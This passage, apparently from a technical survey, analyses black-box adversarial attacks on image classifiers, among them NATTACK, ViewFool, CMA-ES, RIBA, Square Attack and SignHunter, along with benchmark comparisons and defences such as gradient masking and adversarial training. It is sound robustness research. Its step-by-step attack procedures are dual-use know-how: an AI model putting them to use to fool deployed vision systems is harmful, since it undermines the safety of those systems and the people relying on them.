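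The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 and 100 synthetic objects. The second column is the share of sampled viewpoints that the network gets wrong, the third is the share of objects it gets wrong from the centre of the distribution, and the last is the standard deviation of the yaw angle.

| λ | Sampled viewpoints | Centre | Spread in yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 96% | 4.6° |
| 0.0001 | 90.7% | 97% | 6.8° |
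| 0.001 | 90.6% | 98% | 15.7° |
| 0.01 | 88.8% | 98% | 21.6° |
| 0.1 | 88.9% | 98% | 22.2° |
| 1 | 77.0% | 92% | 23.9° |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 makes the spread in yaw almost five times as large and lowers the samples' success rate by about three percentage points. Larger values of λ reduce success further and add little spread. The searches had probably not converged at either end of the table. With λ = 0 the distribution should have kept shrinking, and λ = 1 gave a standard deviation of only 24°, compared with 104° for a uniform distribution over the full circle.

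The gain at the centre, from 96 to 98 objects, is too small to mean much. A wider distribution seems to help more when the rendered image differs from the real one. When Dong, Ruan and colleagues rendered the original 3D models from the centre viewpoint, λ = 0.01 raised the misclassified share from 87% to 91% for the ResNet-50, and from 77% to 88% for ViT-B/16, a transformer network. They also filmed eight real objects from around the viewpoints found with λ = 0.01. The ResNet-50 misclassified seven of them in 81% to 100% of the frames, but never misclassified the eighth, an orange.

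All these rates should be compared with the ResNet-50's 54% error rate on random viewpoints. Because adversarial viewpoints are so common, a distribution can widen with little drop in its success rate. Adversarial pixel perturbations are much rarer among random draws, so the same widening could reduce an attack's success rate far more.

### Many examples from one search

Li and colleagues list as an advantage of NATTACK that one can draw a practically infinite number of adversarial examples from the learned distribution, but almost any attack can supply as many. If the classifier's scores change continuously and an adversarial image lies strictly inside the wrong class's region, every image close enough to it is also adversarial, so adding a little noise to it produces as many examples as one likes. A learned distribution would be distinguished by how much its samples differ from one another.

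Whether the attack learns a distribution also depends on when it stops. With 300 samples per round, a search that stops at the first misclassified image may stop when only one sample in 300 is adversarial. To get a distribution that mostly produces adversarial examples, the attacker has to keep querying after the first success. Once the search ends, if a share p of the samples is adversarial, each further example takes 1/p queries on average.

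ViewFool uses samples from its learned distributions to build a test set of 10,000 images called ImageNet-V. It draws 100 viewpoints from each of 100 distributions, which were learned against the ResNet-50 with λ = 0.01. Most of the 40 classifiers tested were right on 70% to 80% of ordinary views, but none exceeded 50% on ImageNet-V.

A learned width could in principle measure how large the vulnerable region around an image is. NATTACK uses the same σ for every image, so its σ can't measure this, though the share of samples that are adversarial at that σ might. A width learned with an entropy term does vary with the size of the region, but it also depends on λ and describes only the region where the Gaussian settled. In six dimensions, random viewpoints give a more direct measure, since the 54% estimates the adversarial share of the whole search range.

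### Training on a distribution

Adversarial training fits a network to adversarial examples computed against its current weights. Li and colleagues suggest that sampling from a learned distribution could reduce the computation this takes, but leave testing the idea to future work. NATTACK itself looks unpromising for this purpose. With a good starting point it often succeeds in under 100 rounds, but 100 rounds take 30,000 queries for one image, while standard adversarial training takes around seven gradient steps. The distribution also goes out of date as the network's weights change. Whoever trains a network also has its weights, so they don't need black-box estimates.

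Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, accordingly use the pathwise gradient. For each training image they learn a Gaussian with a separate mean and width for every coordinate, pass its samples through ε tanh, and maximise the network's expected cross-entropy plus λ times the entropy, with λ = 0.01. They then update the weights to lower the loss on samples from that distribution. (The printed formula sums the entropy over all coordinates. At this λ the sum would swamp the cross-entropy, so the program presumably averages instead.)

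They compare this with standard adversarial training, which uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to find one adversarial example per image. Below, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every one of six white-box attacks.

| Data set | PGD training | Distributional training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.3% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.5% | 27.1% |
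| SVHN (house numbers) | 73.4% | 75.6% |

Accuracy on unaltered images was the same or slightly higher. The advantage also held under a black-box attack that estimates gradients from random directions, where the CIFAR-10 network kept 56.3% accuracy, against 54.4% after PGD training. The advantage shrank when Dong, Deng and colleagues used a better training recipe with early stopping, to 55.0% against 54.2% after PGD training under a 100-step PGD attack.

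The learned distribution doesn't seem to help by being a stronger attack, since its samples left the PGD-trained network with an accuracy of 49.97% and PGD left it with 50.03%. Its samples are more varied, though, with an average pairwise ℓ2 distance of 1.95, compared with 1.56 for PGD runs from random starting points. If every coordinate sits at one of its two limits, two samples differ in about 31% of their coordinates, and two PGD examples in about 20%. In a further test, raising the entropy weight λ from 0 generally increased both entropy and robustness, but too large a λ reduced robustness again.

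The full method is nearly five times slower than PGD training, because each of its seven steps averages five gradient samples. The extra computation could explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it, because a faster version still reached 50.0% on CIFAR-10. That version trained nearly twice as fast as PGD because a second network predicts the means and widths for each image, which replaces the search.

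The idea doesn't depend on Gaussians. *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) trains on samples from a distribution that, much like π* above, favours high-loss points close to the training image. It reports robust accuracy competitive with or better than several leading methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

In a similar follow-up to ViewFool, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) trains classifiers on learned distributions of adversarial viewpoints, again with an entropy term. A conference paper on the same method, *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), gives two reasons for not reusing ViewFool unchanged: the search is too slow, and a single Gaussian can't cover several separate peaks of the loss, so the trained network overfits to that attack.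 The direction of the divergence predicts this second weakness.

### Do the examples transfer?

If NATTACK's distribution captured something general about an image's adversarial examples, its samples might also fool other networks. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 models, two of them undefended and the rest with published defences. For each model, they took the adversarial examples NATTACK had found for 1,000 images that the model classified correctly, and tested them on the other models. They did the same with BPDA, a white-box attack that uses differentiable approximations in place of the parts of a defence that block gradients.

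NATTACK's examples transferred less well than BPDA's. For both attacks, transfer between defended models was weaker than earlier work had found between undefended ones. Examples also transferred more easily from a defended model to an undefended one than the reverse. Those made against adversarially trained models worked fairly well on other defences, but adversarially trained models resisted examples made against other models. Surrogates are therefore less useful for attacking defended models, which, as Li and colleagues point out, makes white-box attacks less of a practical threat to those models.

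Li and colleagues suspect that BPDA transfers better because its gradients expose what the networks have in common. Another reason could be NATTACK's margin loss, which does not reward going beyond the decision boundary. An example that barely fools one model is less likely to fool another. Huang and Zhang relied on the same reasoning when they trained TREMBA's decoder to fool its surrogate by a margin κ. Running NATTACK with such a margin would test this explanation.

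ViewFool's results suggest that the spread of the distribution matters too. Viewpoints sampled from distributions learned against ResNet-50 fooled each of the nine other networks more often with the entropy term (λ = 0.01) than without it (λ = 0), by 1.4 to 6.1 points. They fooled ResNet-50 itself less often. With ViT-B/16 as the source, the entropy term improved transfer to six of the nine networks and reduced it for three.

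## Other ways to use the answers, and how the attacks compare

The NES attack and NATTACK use each batch of answers for a single update and then discard it. The old answers remain correct because the model hasn't changed. They may still be informative about the images the attack tries next, so some methods try to use each answer for more than one update. Others only check whether a change lowered the loss, without estimating a gradient.

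### Why old samples are hard to reuse

Suppose an update has changed the parameters from θ to θ′. The attacker now needs an average over the new distribution but has samples from the old one. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each old sample the weight

w(z) = π(z|θ′) / π(z|θ).

The average of w(z) f(z) ∇θ′ log π(z|θ′) over the old distribution equals the gradient of J at θ′. The attacker chose both densities, so it can compute the weights w(z) without any queries.

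But the weights soon become very uneven. For a Gaussian with fixed σ whose centre has moved by r standard deviations, the average of w² is exp(r²). By the usual rule of thumb, b old samples are then about as useful as b × exp(−r²) new ones. That is 78% of b after a move of half a standard deviation, but less than 2% after a move of two.

In high dimensions, r is large even if each coordinate moves only slightly. One NATTACK update on a CIFAR-10 image moves a typical latent coordinate by 0.005, which over 3,072 coordinates is a distance of about 0.26, or 2.6 standard deviations. The 300 old samples are then worth less than half of one new sample. A step of the NES attack on Inception-v3 covers a distance of about 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.001, or about 5,200 standard deviations, so the old samples are worth nothing.

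Wierstra and colleagues use a gentler method called importance mixing, which keeps some old samples at full weight and drops the rest:

1. Keep each old sample with probability min(1, (1 − α)w), where α is the smallest share of new samples the attacker will accept.
2. Fill up the batch with draws from the new distribution, accepting each with probability max(α, 1 − 1/w).

The two probabilities make the mixed batch follow the new distribution. The second test comes before the query, so rejected draws use no queries. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) reports a fivefold reduction in evaluations. *Importance mixing* (2018), which tested several evolution strategies, also found a significant reduction, but an extended version did little better. The paper concludes that sample reuse can't be improved much further.

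With NATTACK's settings, mixing would keep mostly the old samples with low losses, so the new batch would be biased. This is because the attack used those same samples to choose the new centre. The update is a weighted sum of 300 almost perpendicular noise vectors, so a sample's weight w depends mainly on its own contribution to that sum. Log w is roughly −8 times the sample's standardised loss, plus a constant and some noise of size 2.6. If the samples were independent of the update, mixing would keep at most about 20% of them.

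The ratio of these two effects, 8 to 2.6, is √(d/b), so the bias is small only if the batch is much larger than the number of coordinates. The batch was that large for the test functions in the early work on natural evolution strategies, but it isn't for images.

### CMA-ES

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) discards its samples but keeps a summary of which steps worked. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) calls it the most popular and most efficient evolution strategy. It searches with a Gaussian that has centre μ and covariance σ²C, where the matrix C describes the shape of the distribution and σ its overall size. One round works as follows:

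1. Draw b samples z_i = μ + σy_i, where y_i is Gaussian noise with covariance C.
2. Evaluate them and sort them by loss.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the best samples, often the best half, with the largest weights on the lowest losses.
4. Update C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂)C + c₁ppᵀ + c₂ Σ w_i y_i y_iᵀ, where the sum runs over the selected samples, the w_i are the weights from step 3, and p is a decaying sum of the centre's recent moves.
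5. Increase σ if recent moves of the centre point in similar directions, and reduce it if they cancel.

The tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) explains that a small batch can't provide a reliable covariance matrix on its own, so step 4 combines it with information from earlier batches. The decaying sums in steps 4 and 5, called evolution paths, record how consecutive successful moves are correlated, which a single batch can't show.

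The update of the centre in step 3 is similar to the score-function method. The natural gradient for a Gaussian mean is the average of f(z)(z − μ), and step 3 has the same form but replaces the losses with weights based on rank. *Theoretical foundation for CMA-ES from information geometric perspective* (2012) also interprets step 3 and the last term of step 4 as maximum-likelihood estimates.

CMA-ES uses only the ranks of the candidates, so it doesn't need numerical losses. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) had people do the ranking. Participants picked the candidates that looked most like the original image, and the algorithm updated its distribution from their choices. The search found misclassified examples on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs, with at most 20 candidates per round and 200 rounds, and around ten questions per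 participant.

CMA-ES did much better than a version of NES in the comparison by Qiu and colleagues, but its covariance matrix C probably had little to do with that. They searched over a 32 × 32 × 3 grid, for which C has 4.7 million distinct entries. The usual learning rates for C shrink as 1/d², to around one in a million here, so 400 rounds would change C by less than 0.1%. The usual rule for the step size σ also takes hundreds of rounds to react in so many dimensions. If the program used standard settings, it was effectively using a nearly fixed round Gaussian, a batch of 25 and an update based on ranks, all of which an attacker could add to NES.

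### A critic in place of the score function

RIBA, the attack modelled on reinforcement learning, reuses old answers without weighting them. Its search distribution is a Gaussian with a separate mean and width for each coordinate, and it spends one query per round:

1. Draw a perturbation δ = μ + σ ⊙ ξ, where ξ is standard normal noise, and query the model with the altered image clip(x + ε tanh δ, 0, 1).
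2. Stop if the model mislabels the image. Otherwise, store δ together with its reward r, the log-probability margin with its sign reversed.
3. Take 40 gradient steps on a small network Q(δ), the critic, to reduce the squared error (Q(δ) − r)² on stored pairs.
4. Take 120 gradient steps on μ and σ to lower E[α log π(δ) − Q(δ)], which favours perturbations that the critic rates highly and, through the entropy term, a wide distribution.

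Before the first round, the attack stores the answers for five random perturbations. The algorithm simplifies soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method for agents that act in a changing environment. The attack always works on the same image, so its environment never changes, and each episode lasts one step. The critic therefore predicts only the immediate reward instead of a long-term return.

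Step 4 uses the pathwise gradient, which a black-box attacker can't apply to the attacked model. But the attacker can differentiate the critic to compute the derivative of Q(μ + σ ⊙ ξ) with respect to μ and σ without another query. Old samples need no importance weights because the critic learns the reward at particular points rather than an average over a distribution, so stored pairs stay correct when the Gaussian moves.

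In exchange, the attack's direction is no longer guaranteed to be right on average. Steps 3 and 4 can move the Gaussian towards perturbations whose reward the critic overestimates. The attack then tests one of them with its next query and adds the true reward to the store.

The critic has one hidden layer of six units and, for a CIFAR-10 image, about 18,400 weights. Half of the attacks in the main experiment ended within 50 queries, which is too few to determine the slope of the reward in 3,072 dimensions. Ordinary gradient descent changes the first layer's weights only by combinations of the stored perturbations, so the learned slope lies in the space they span. RIBA's optimiser rescales each weight separately, so this doesn't hold exactly for RIBA. For a linear loss and 50 random directions, the best possible cosine with the true gradient is about √(50/3,072), or 0.13. The projection estimator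 of Lin and colleagues has the same limit.

The critic is therefore still limited by the small number of queries. But RIBA can use all the answers so far in every update. After 50 queries, it has updated its distribution about 50 times, while NATTACK, with its published batch size, hasn't finished its first batch.

### Searching the corners of the ball

Square Attack, the random search that many newer attacks try to beat, uses even less of each answer. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, observed that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have every coordinate at one of its limits, like the best perturbation for a linear loss. Their attack therefore keeps almost every coordinate at x + ε or x − ε from the first query. It starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random sign in each colour channel, and then repeats three steps:

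1. Choose a square of a given size at a random position.
2. In each colour channel, set the whole square to x + ε or x − ε at random.
3. Query the model and keep the change only if the loss has fallen.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack halves their area eight times, after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, squares that start at 30% of the image's area are 18 pixels wide at first and one pixel wide after the last halving.

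The attack uses only one bit from each answer, whether the loss fell. It makes up for this by making large changes and by giving neighbouring pixels the same change, which exploits the similarity of neighbouring gradients, as Bandits does. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search reaches points with small gradients on smooth functions, but one of the proof's conditions doesn't directly hold for their squares, so the evidence for the squares is mainly experimental. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, they report that their attack needs 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter, the best earlier attack.

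SignHunter, from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), also searches the corners, but in a fixed order. It flips the signs of large blocks of coordinates first, keeps the flips that help, and then moves to smaller blocks. For example, if changing each of four coordinates by +ε alters the loss by 3, 1, −2 and −1, then starting with four plus signs raises the loss by 1. Flipping all four signs lowers the loss to 1 below its original value, so SignHunter keeps that flip. Flipping the first half back raises the loss, but flipping the second half back gives (−, −, +, +), which puts the loss 7 below its original value, the largest decrease possible.

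That took four queries because neighbouring coordinates agreed in sign. If they don't, the search has to go down to single coordinates and needs about 2d queries to find every sign, about twice as many as measuring each slope separately. In practice SignHunter is a greedy search, since it keeps only flips that lower the measured loss and never averages noisy directions into an estimate. Its inventors, however, present it as a way to estimate the signs of the gradient, and benchmarks class it as gradient estimation.

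Square Attack draws its proposals from a distribution, but its schedule is designed by hand. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) replaces that schedule with two small networks. One sets the size of the next square from the number of queries so far and the share of recent proposals that lowered the loss. The other assigns probabilities to the eight possible colours, while the square's position stays uniformly random.

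They trained both networks on a CIFAR-10 model they had full access to, using its gradients to make each proposal raise the model's classification loss as much as possible in the next step. This ignores later steps but avoids differentiating through thousands of queries. Once trained, the networks need only the answers to queries. On other CIFAR-10 models, the learned attack lowered accuracy under attack by up to 5.6 percentage points more than the hand-made schedules did, and on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the improvement reached 20%. These are the largest gains across many models and query budgets, so the typical gain is smaller. Still, a rule learned on one small data set carried over to others, which suggests that the right square size depends more on the progress of the search than on the particular model.

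### RIBA against Square Attack

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* compares RIBA with Square Attack and SimBA, a random search that adds or subtracts one fixed direction at a time. The attacks were untargeted and had a limit of 10,000 queries. The reported means and medians include only successful attacks. The CIFAR-10 test used a radius of 8/255 and all 9,498 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly. The ImageNet tests used a radius of 0.05 and 1,000 images.

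| Target | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.8% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
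| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

On CIFAR-10, RIBA needed about a quarter fewer queries than Square Attack by either measure. But its researchers had tuned RIBA on that same network and ran the other attacks with their suggested settings, so tuning may explain part of the gap. On ImageNet, they kept RIBA's CIFAR-10 settings except for how they enlarged its 32 × 32 perturbation, and Square Attack needed fewer queries on average on both networks.

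The researchers argue that RIBA is better on difficult images. On the hardest 5% of the Inception-v3 images, it needed a mean of 2,069 queries, against 2,779 for Square Attack. If the hardest 5% was picked separately for each attack, the other 95% took RIBA a mean of about 143 queries and Square Attack about 86. The pattern is reversed on the transformer ViT-B/16, where RIBA has the lower median but a much higher mean, so it must have done worse on the images that took longest. The researchers attribute Square Attack's higher median on this network to its use of stripes, which its inventors chose because convolutional networks are sensitive to them.

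The paper also tests RIBA on 100 images against a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. RIBA succeeded on 18% of the images, and PGD, a white-box attack, had the same success rate with up to 10,000 gradient steps. With only 100 images, each rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. The test included no other black-box attack.

More importantly, none of the experiments include NES or NATTACK. A run with the same Gaussian, tanh and log-probability margin, but a score-function update, would show what the critic contributes. Without that run, we can't rule out that the wide noise and the choice of loss account for some of the advantage.

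The researchers also claim that grouping queries into batches when attacking a single image is "a unique property of RIBA", but the NES attack, NATTACK and CG-Attack can also send a whole batch in one call, because no sample in a batch depends on the answers to the others. In the researchers' test, sending eight perturbations at a time cut the number of calls to the model from 107 to 24, and sending 64 at a time cut it to 13. The total number of queries rose to about 190 and 830 respectively.

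The contrast does hold for Square Attack and SimBA, where each proposal builds on the last accepted one. An attacker could still test several proposals at once and keep the best, but this would take extra queries. RIBA is more flexible because it can update after a single answer or after 64.

### What a mean over successes hides

Most papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only, which makes attacks that fail often look more efficient than they are. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark with 29 query-based attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that some images are hard for every attack, apparently because they lie far from the decision boundary. A weak attack's average leaves out these images because the attack fails on them, while a stronger attack's average rises because it succeeds after thousands of queries.

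Qiu and colleagues report the mean both ways, which is unusual. The table shows their untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The (1+1) evolution strategy keeps one perturbation, tries one random change at a time, and accepts the change if it improves the attack.

| Algorithm | Success rate | Mean over successes | Mean with failures counted as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1) evolution strategy | 70.7% | 89 | 2,994 |
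| NES, one sample per update | 89.8% | 533 | 1,496 |
| CMA-ES | 99.9% | 281 | 294 |

The (1+1) strategy looks three times as fast as CMA-ES by the first mean and ten times as slow by the second. The medians over all images are 17, 19 and 21 queries, too close to separate the methods. Qiu and colleagues point out that at this radius and above, random noise is often enough for an attack to succeed, so results on a typical image are little evidence of how well an algorithm searches.

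The results for SignHunter contain a similar case. In one test on 1,000 images, SignHunter failed on 4% and needed a mean of 1,064 queries on the rest. ZOSignSGD, an attack that follows the signs of an estimated gradient, failed on 75% and needed a mean of 881 on the rest. If each failure counted as 10,000 queries, the means would be about 1,420 for SignHunter and 7,720 for ZOSignSGD.

### The attacks under one query limit

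Feng and colleagues ran their CG-Attack and ten others with a limit of 10,000 queries, using source code released by each attack's inventors. The next table shows five of them in untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The last column is calculated from the others and counts each failed attack as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean over successes | Median over successes | Mean with failures at the limit |
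|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 91.2% | 169 | 62 | about 1,030 |
| NATTACK | 99.6% | 767 | 628 | about 800 |
| SimBA | 93.2% | 432 | 235 | about 1,080 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 135 | 47 | 135 |
| CG-Attack | 100% | 82 | 1 | 82 |

The usual mean leaves out failures, and by that measure NES needs less than a quarter as many queries as NATTACK. If each failure is counted at the full query limit, NES has the higher mean. The two means are equal when each failure counts as about 7,300 queries. NES still needs fewer queries for most images, as the medians show. NATTACK uses 300 queries a round, so even three updates take 900, but it hardly ever fails.

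The correction can also change which attack ranks first. On an ImageNet ResNet, CG-Attack had a mean of 210 queries and SignHunter 278, but CG-Attack failed on 2.7% of the images and SignHunter on none. Counting each failure as the full query limit raises CG-Attack's mean to about 475. CG-Attack stays ahead of SignHunter on the other three ImageNet networks.

The attacks' success rates differ much more when the task is harder. In the next table, the targeted attacks aim for the class "airplane", and the last two columns are for networks trained on adversarial examples.

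| Attack | CIFAR-10 ResNet, targeted | ImageNet ResNet, untargeted | Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 68.7% | 91.2% | 13.2% | 10.3% |
| NATTACK | 99.1% | 95.3% | 26.1% | 29.7% |
| SimBA | 100% | 96.7% | 29.6% | 25.7% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 100% | 58.1% | 60.1% |
| CG-Attack | 99.9% | 97.3% | 58.5% | 63.3% |

On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, NATTACK succeeds twice as often as NES, and SignHunter more than twice as often as NATTACK. SignHunter's success rate differs by only 0.4 points from that of CG-Attack, which learned from three surrogate models. This difference is within sampling error, since a success rate near 58% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. When CG-Attack's surrogates were also adversarially trained, it succeeded more often than SignHunter, as reported earlier.

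These results fit the earlier calculation that the NES attack's noisy sign steps achieve only a small part of the possible reduction in the loss. SignHunter holds every coordinate at a limit and keeps every flip that helped. SimBA also avoids gradient estimates but does only about as well as NATTACK, so avoiding them isn't enough by itself. SimBA changes the image in small steps that it can't undo, whereas SignHunter changes large blocks by the full amount.

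Feng and colleagues left out Square Attack, but Zheng and colleagues included it in their benchmark, BlackboxBench. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, they found that Square Attack was the best random search attack and SignHunter the best of the attacks they class as gradient estimation. The best attacks overall, MCG and PRGF, combine queries with surrogate models, as CG-Attack does. The benchmark isn't fully independent, because its corresponding author, Baoyuan Wu, also co-authored CG-Attack. Five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images gave nearly the same results, so the choice of images seems to matter little.

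BlackboxBench also averages queries over successes only. Zheng and colleagues divide this mean by the success rate to compare how hard different networks are to attack, but this does little to correct for the missing failures. For NES and NATTACK in the CIFAR-10 table above, it gives 186 and 770, almost the same as the original means. They also report that most attacks before 2022 improved either the success rate or the number of queries, but not both. The averaging method could explain part of that pattern, since an attack's mean rises when it starts to succeed on harder images.

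## Defences and what they do to the estimate

A score-function attack needs an image near the original that fools the network, and model outputs accurate enough to guide the search towards it. Some defences hide the network's gradient, which mainly hinders white-box attacks. Others alter the scores the model returns. Adversarial training changes the network so that fewer nearby images fool it. A defence that only obstructs the search does not remove the adversarial examples, so a better search may still find them.

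### Hidden gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the network's gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest of 16 brightness levels before the image enters the network. A tiny change in a pixel then usually has no effect, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the input is zero almost everywhere, and a white-box attack that follows the gradient cannot make progress.

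The score-function estimator still works, as it did on the step-shaped loss, if its samples lie far enough apart. Take a one-dimensional loss that equals z rounded to the nearest multiple of q, which is a staircase around a straight line of slope 1. Each jump has height q, and under Gaussian noise of width σ the smoothed loss has the slope

dJ/dμ = Σ q · N(t|μ, σ²),

where the sum runs over the positions t of the jumps.

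| Width σ | Slope in the middle of a step | Slope at a jump |
|---|---|---|
| q/10 | 0.00003 | 4.0 |
| q/4 | 0.43 | 1.6 |
| q/2 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Noise half a step wide is enough to recover the trend almost exactly. At a tenth of a step, the search sees the staircase.

ZOO measures slopes over a very narrow range, moving one pixel at a time by 0.0001 in each direction. If thermometer encoding represents brightness in 16 discrete levels, these moves cross a jump between levels for about 0.3% of pixels, and the measured slope is zero for the rest. In tests by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on 99.3% of images against an undefended network and on none against a network with thermometer encoding. The NES attack, whose width they had tuned, succeeded on 96.5% against the thermometer-encoded network.

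Some defences process the same image differently each time, for instance by dropping random neurons. The estimate is then unbiased for the gradient of the loss averaged over that randomness, but its variance is higher.

Training can also cause masking. In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 100 added to its logits. The network kept 88.1% accuracy under a white-box PGD attack that maximised the cross-entropy, but its accuracy fell to 0.0% when the attack used the Carlini–Wagner margin instead. The training had made the cross-entropy loss ineffective for finding adversarial examples without making the network any harder to fool.

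Park and colleagues suspect that the cross-entropy attack got stuck in a local maximum, but saturation seems at least as likely. To overcome noise that large, the network has to separate its logits by hundreds. Softmax then returns exactly 1 and 0 in standard floating-point arithmetic, so the gradient of the cross-entropy is zero. A black-box attacker who sees only probabilities would face the same flat loss.

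### NATTACK against 13 defences

In 2019 Li and colleagues tested NATTACK on 13 defences from the previous two years, using the data set and perturbation limit from each defence's paper. The table gives each network's accuracy on unaltered images and then the attack success rates, all in per cent. BPDA is the white-box attack from the transfer tests.

| Defence | Accuracy | BPDA | ZOO | NES | NATTACK |
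|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10* | | | | | |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 46.9 | 16.9 | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Adversarial training, Bayesian network | 79.7 | 48.3 | – | – | 75.3 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 88.5 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 42.3 | 91.2 |
| Cascade adversarial training | 75.6 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 68.4 | 97.7 |
| Adv-GAN | 90.9 | 48.9 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 98.3 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 66.9 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 100 |
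| Thermometer encoding | 92.8 | 100 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | 93.3 | 100 | 5.9 | 96.2 | 100 |
| Random self-ensemble | 91.4 | – | – | – | 100 |
| *ImageNet* | | | | | |
| Guided denoiser | 79.1 | 100 | – | – | 95.5 |
| Random resizing and padding | 77.8 | 100 | 6.7 | 45.9 | 96.5 |
| Input transformations | 77.6 | 100 | 38.3 | 66.5 | 100 |
| Pixel deflection | 69.1 | 97.0 | – | 8.5 | 100 |

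NATTACK succeeded on every image against six defences and on more than 90% of images against five others. Its success rate was lower against standard adversarial training (47.9%) and the Bayesian form of it (75.3%). If those rates cover only images that were classified correctly before the attack, the first network still got about 45% of all test images right under attack, and the Bayesian one about 20%.

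By default, NATTACK could use up to 180,000 queries per image. With these settings it broke most of the defences outright and fooled the others on about 90% of inputs, according to the paper. Li and colleagues retuned the attack for the rest, so some of the published rates may have required more than 180,000 queries per image. Under the 10,000-query limit of later comparisons, NATTACK's success rate against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was only 26.1%.

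The comparison with BPDA helps to identify masking. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so a black-box attack that does much better is a sign that the white-box attack followed bad gradients. On Adv-GAN, for example, BPDA reached 48.9% and NATTACK 98.3%. On standard adversarial training the rates differ by one point, which is within sampling error for the 1,000 images tested, so there is no sign of a hidden gradient there. (A badly tuned white-box attack would produce the same gap as masking, so the comparison is a warning and not a proof.)

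Randomness slowed the search. Li and colleagues plotted the attack's success rate against the number of rounds. The attack eventually defeated SAP completely, but its success rate rose much more slowly than it did against the undefended network. With a tight query limit, SAP would have looked like a good defence.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training raises the loss of images inside the allowed set S. Unlike the other defences in this section, it can protect the network however many queries the attacker makes, because no search distribution can produce an adversarial image if S contains none.

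Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In a comparison by Park and colleagues on one architecture, it reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 95.3% to 86.3%, while raising accuracy under the margin-based PGD attack from 0 to 48.6%. Adding their logit noise during adversarial training gave 2.6 points higher accuracy on unaltered images than adversarial training alone, but 6.5 points lower accuracy under that attack.

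Newer adversarially trained networks seem harder to fool. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, RIBA and white-box PGD each succeeded on 18% of 100 images, compared with 47.9% in 2019. The 2019 result came from a different attack with a larger budget, but PGD had the gradient and did no better than RIBA, so a shortage of queries probably doesn't explain the lower rate.

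### Noise in the answers

A service can instead return slightly wrong scores. Independent errors of variance τ² in the losses add dτ²/(bσ²) to the variance of the estimate. They contribute b terms, one for each error ξ_i, of the form ξ_i u_i/(bσ), and each term has mean zero and total variance dτ²/(b²σ²).

Mirrored pairs give the same result. The error in each pair's difference has variance 2τ². Dividing the difference by 2σ makes this τ²/(2σ²) per coordinate, and averaging over the b/2 pairs gives τ²/(bσ²).

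With a good baseline, the variance without noise was about d‖g‖²/b. Noise therefore multiplies the number of queries needed for a given accuracy by about 1 + τ²/(σ²‖g‖²). Since σ‖g‖ is the standard deviation of the true losses within a batch, this factor depends on how large the noise is relative to the differences the attacker is trying to measure. The next table uses the earlier example with ‖g‖² = 10.

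| Noise τ | Query factor at σ = 0.1 | Query factor at σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.001 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 11 | about 100,000 |

The same noise that barely affects a wide search can stop a narrow one.

As in the label-only setting, repeating queries doesn't help a score-function attack with a fixed budget of b queries. Sending each image k times leaves only b/k directions, which makes the slope term k times larger without reducing the noise term.

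Random search accepts or rejects each change by comparing two losses, so it doesn't average over a batch. If the true difference is a tenth of τ, the attack would have to average about 540 answers for each of the two images to choose correctly 95% of the time. Noise should therefore hurt Square Attack and SignHunter more than the NES attack, which reverses their usual order.

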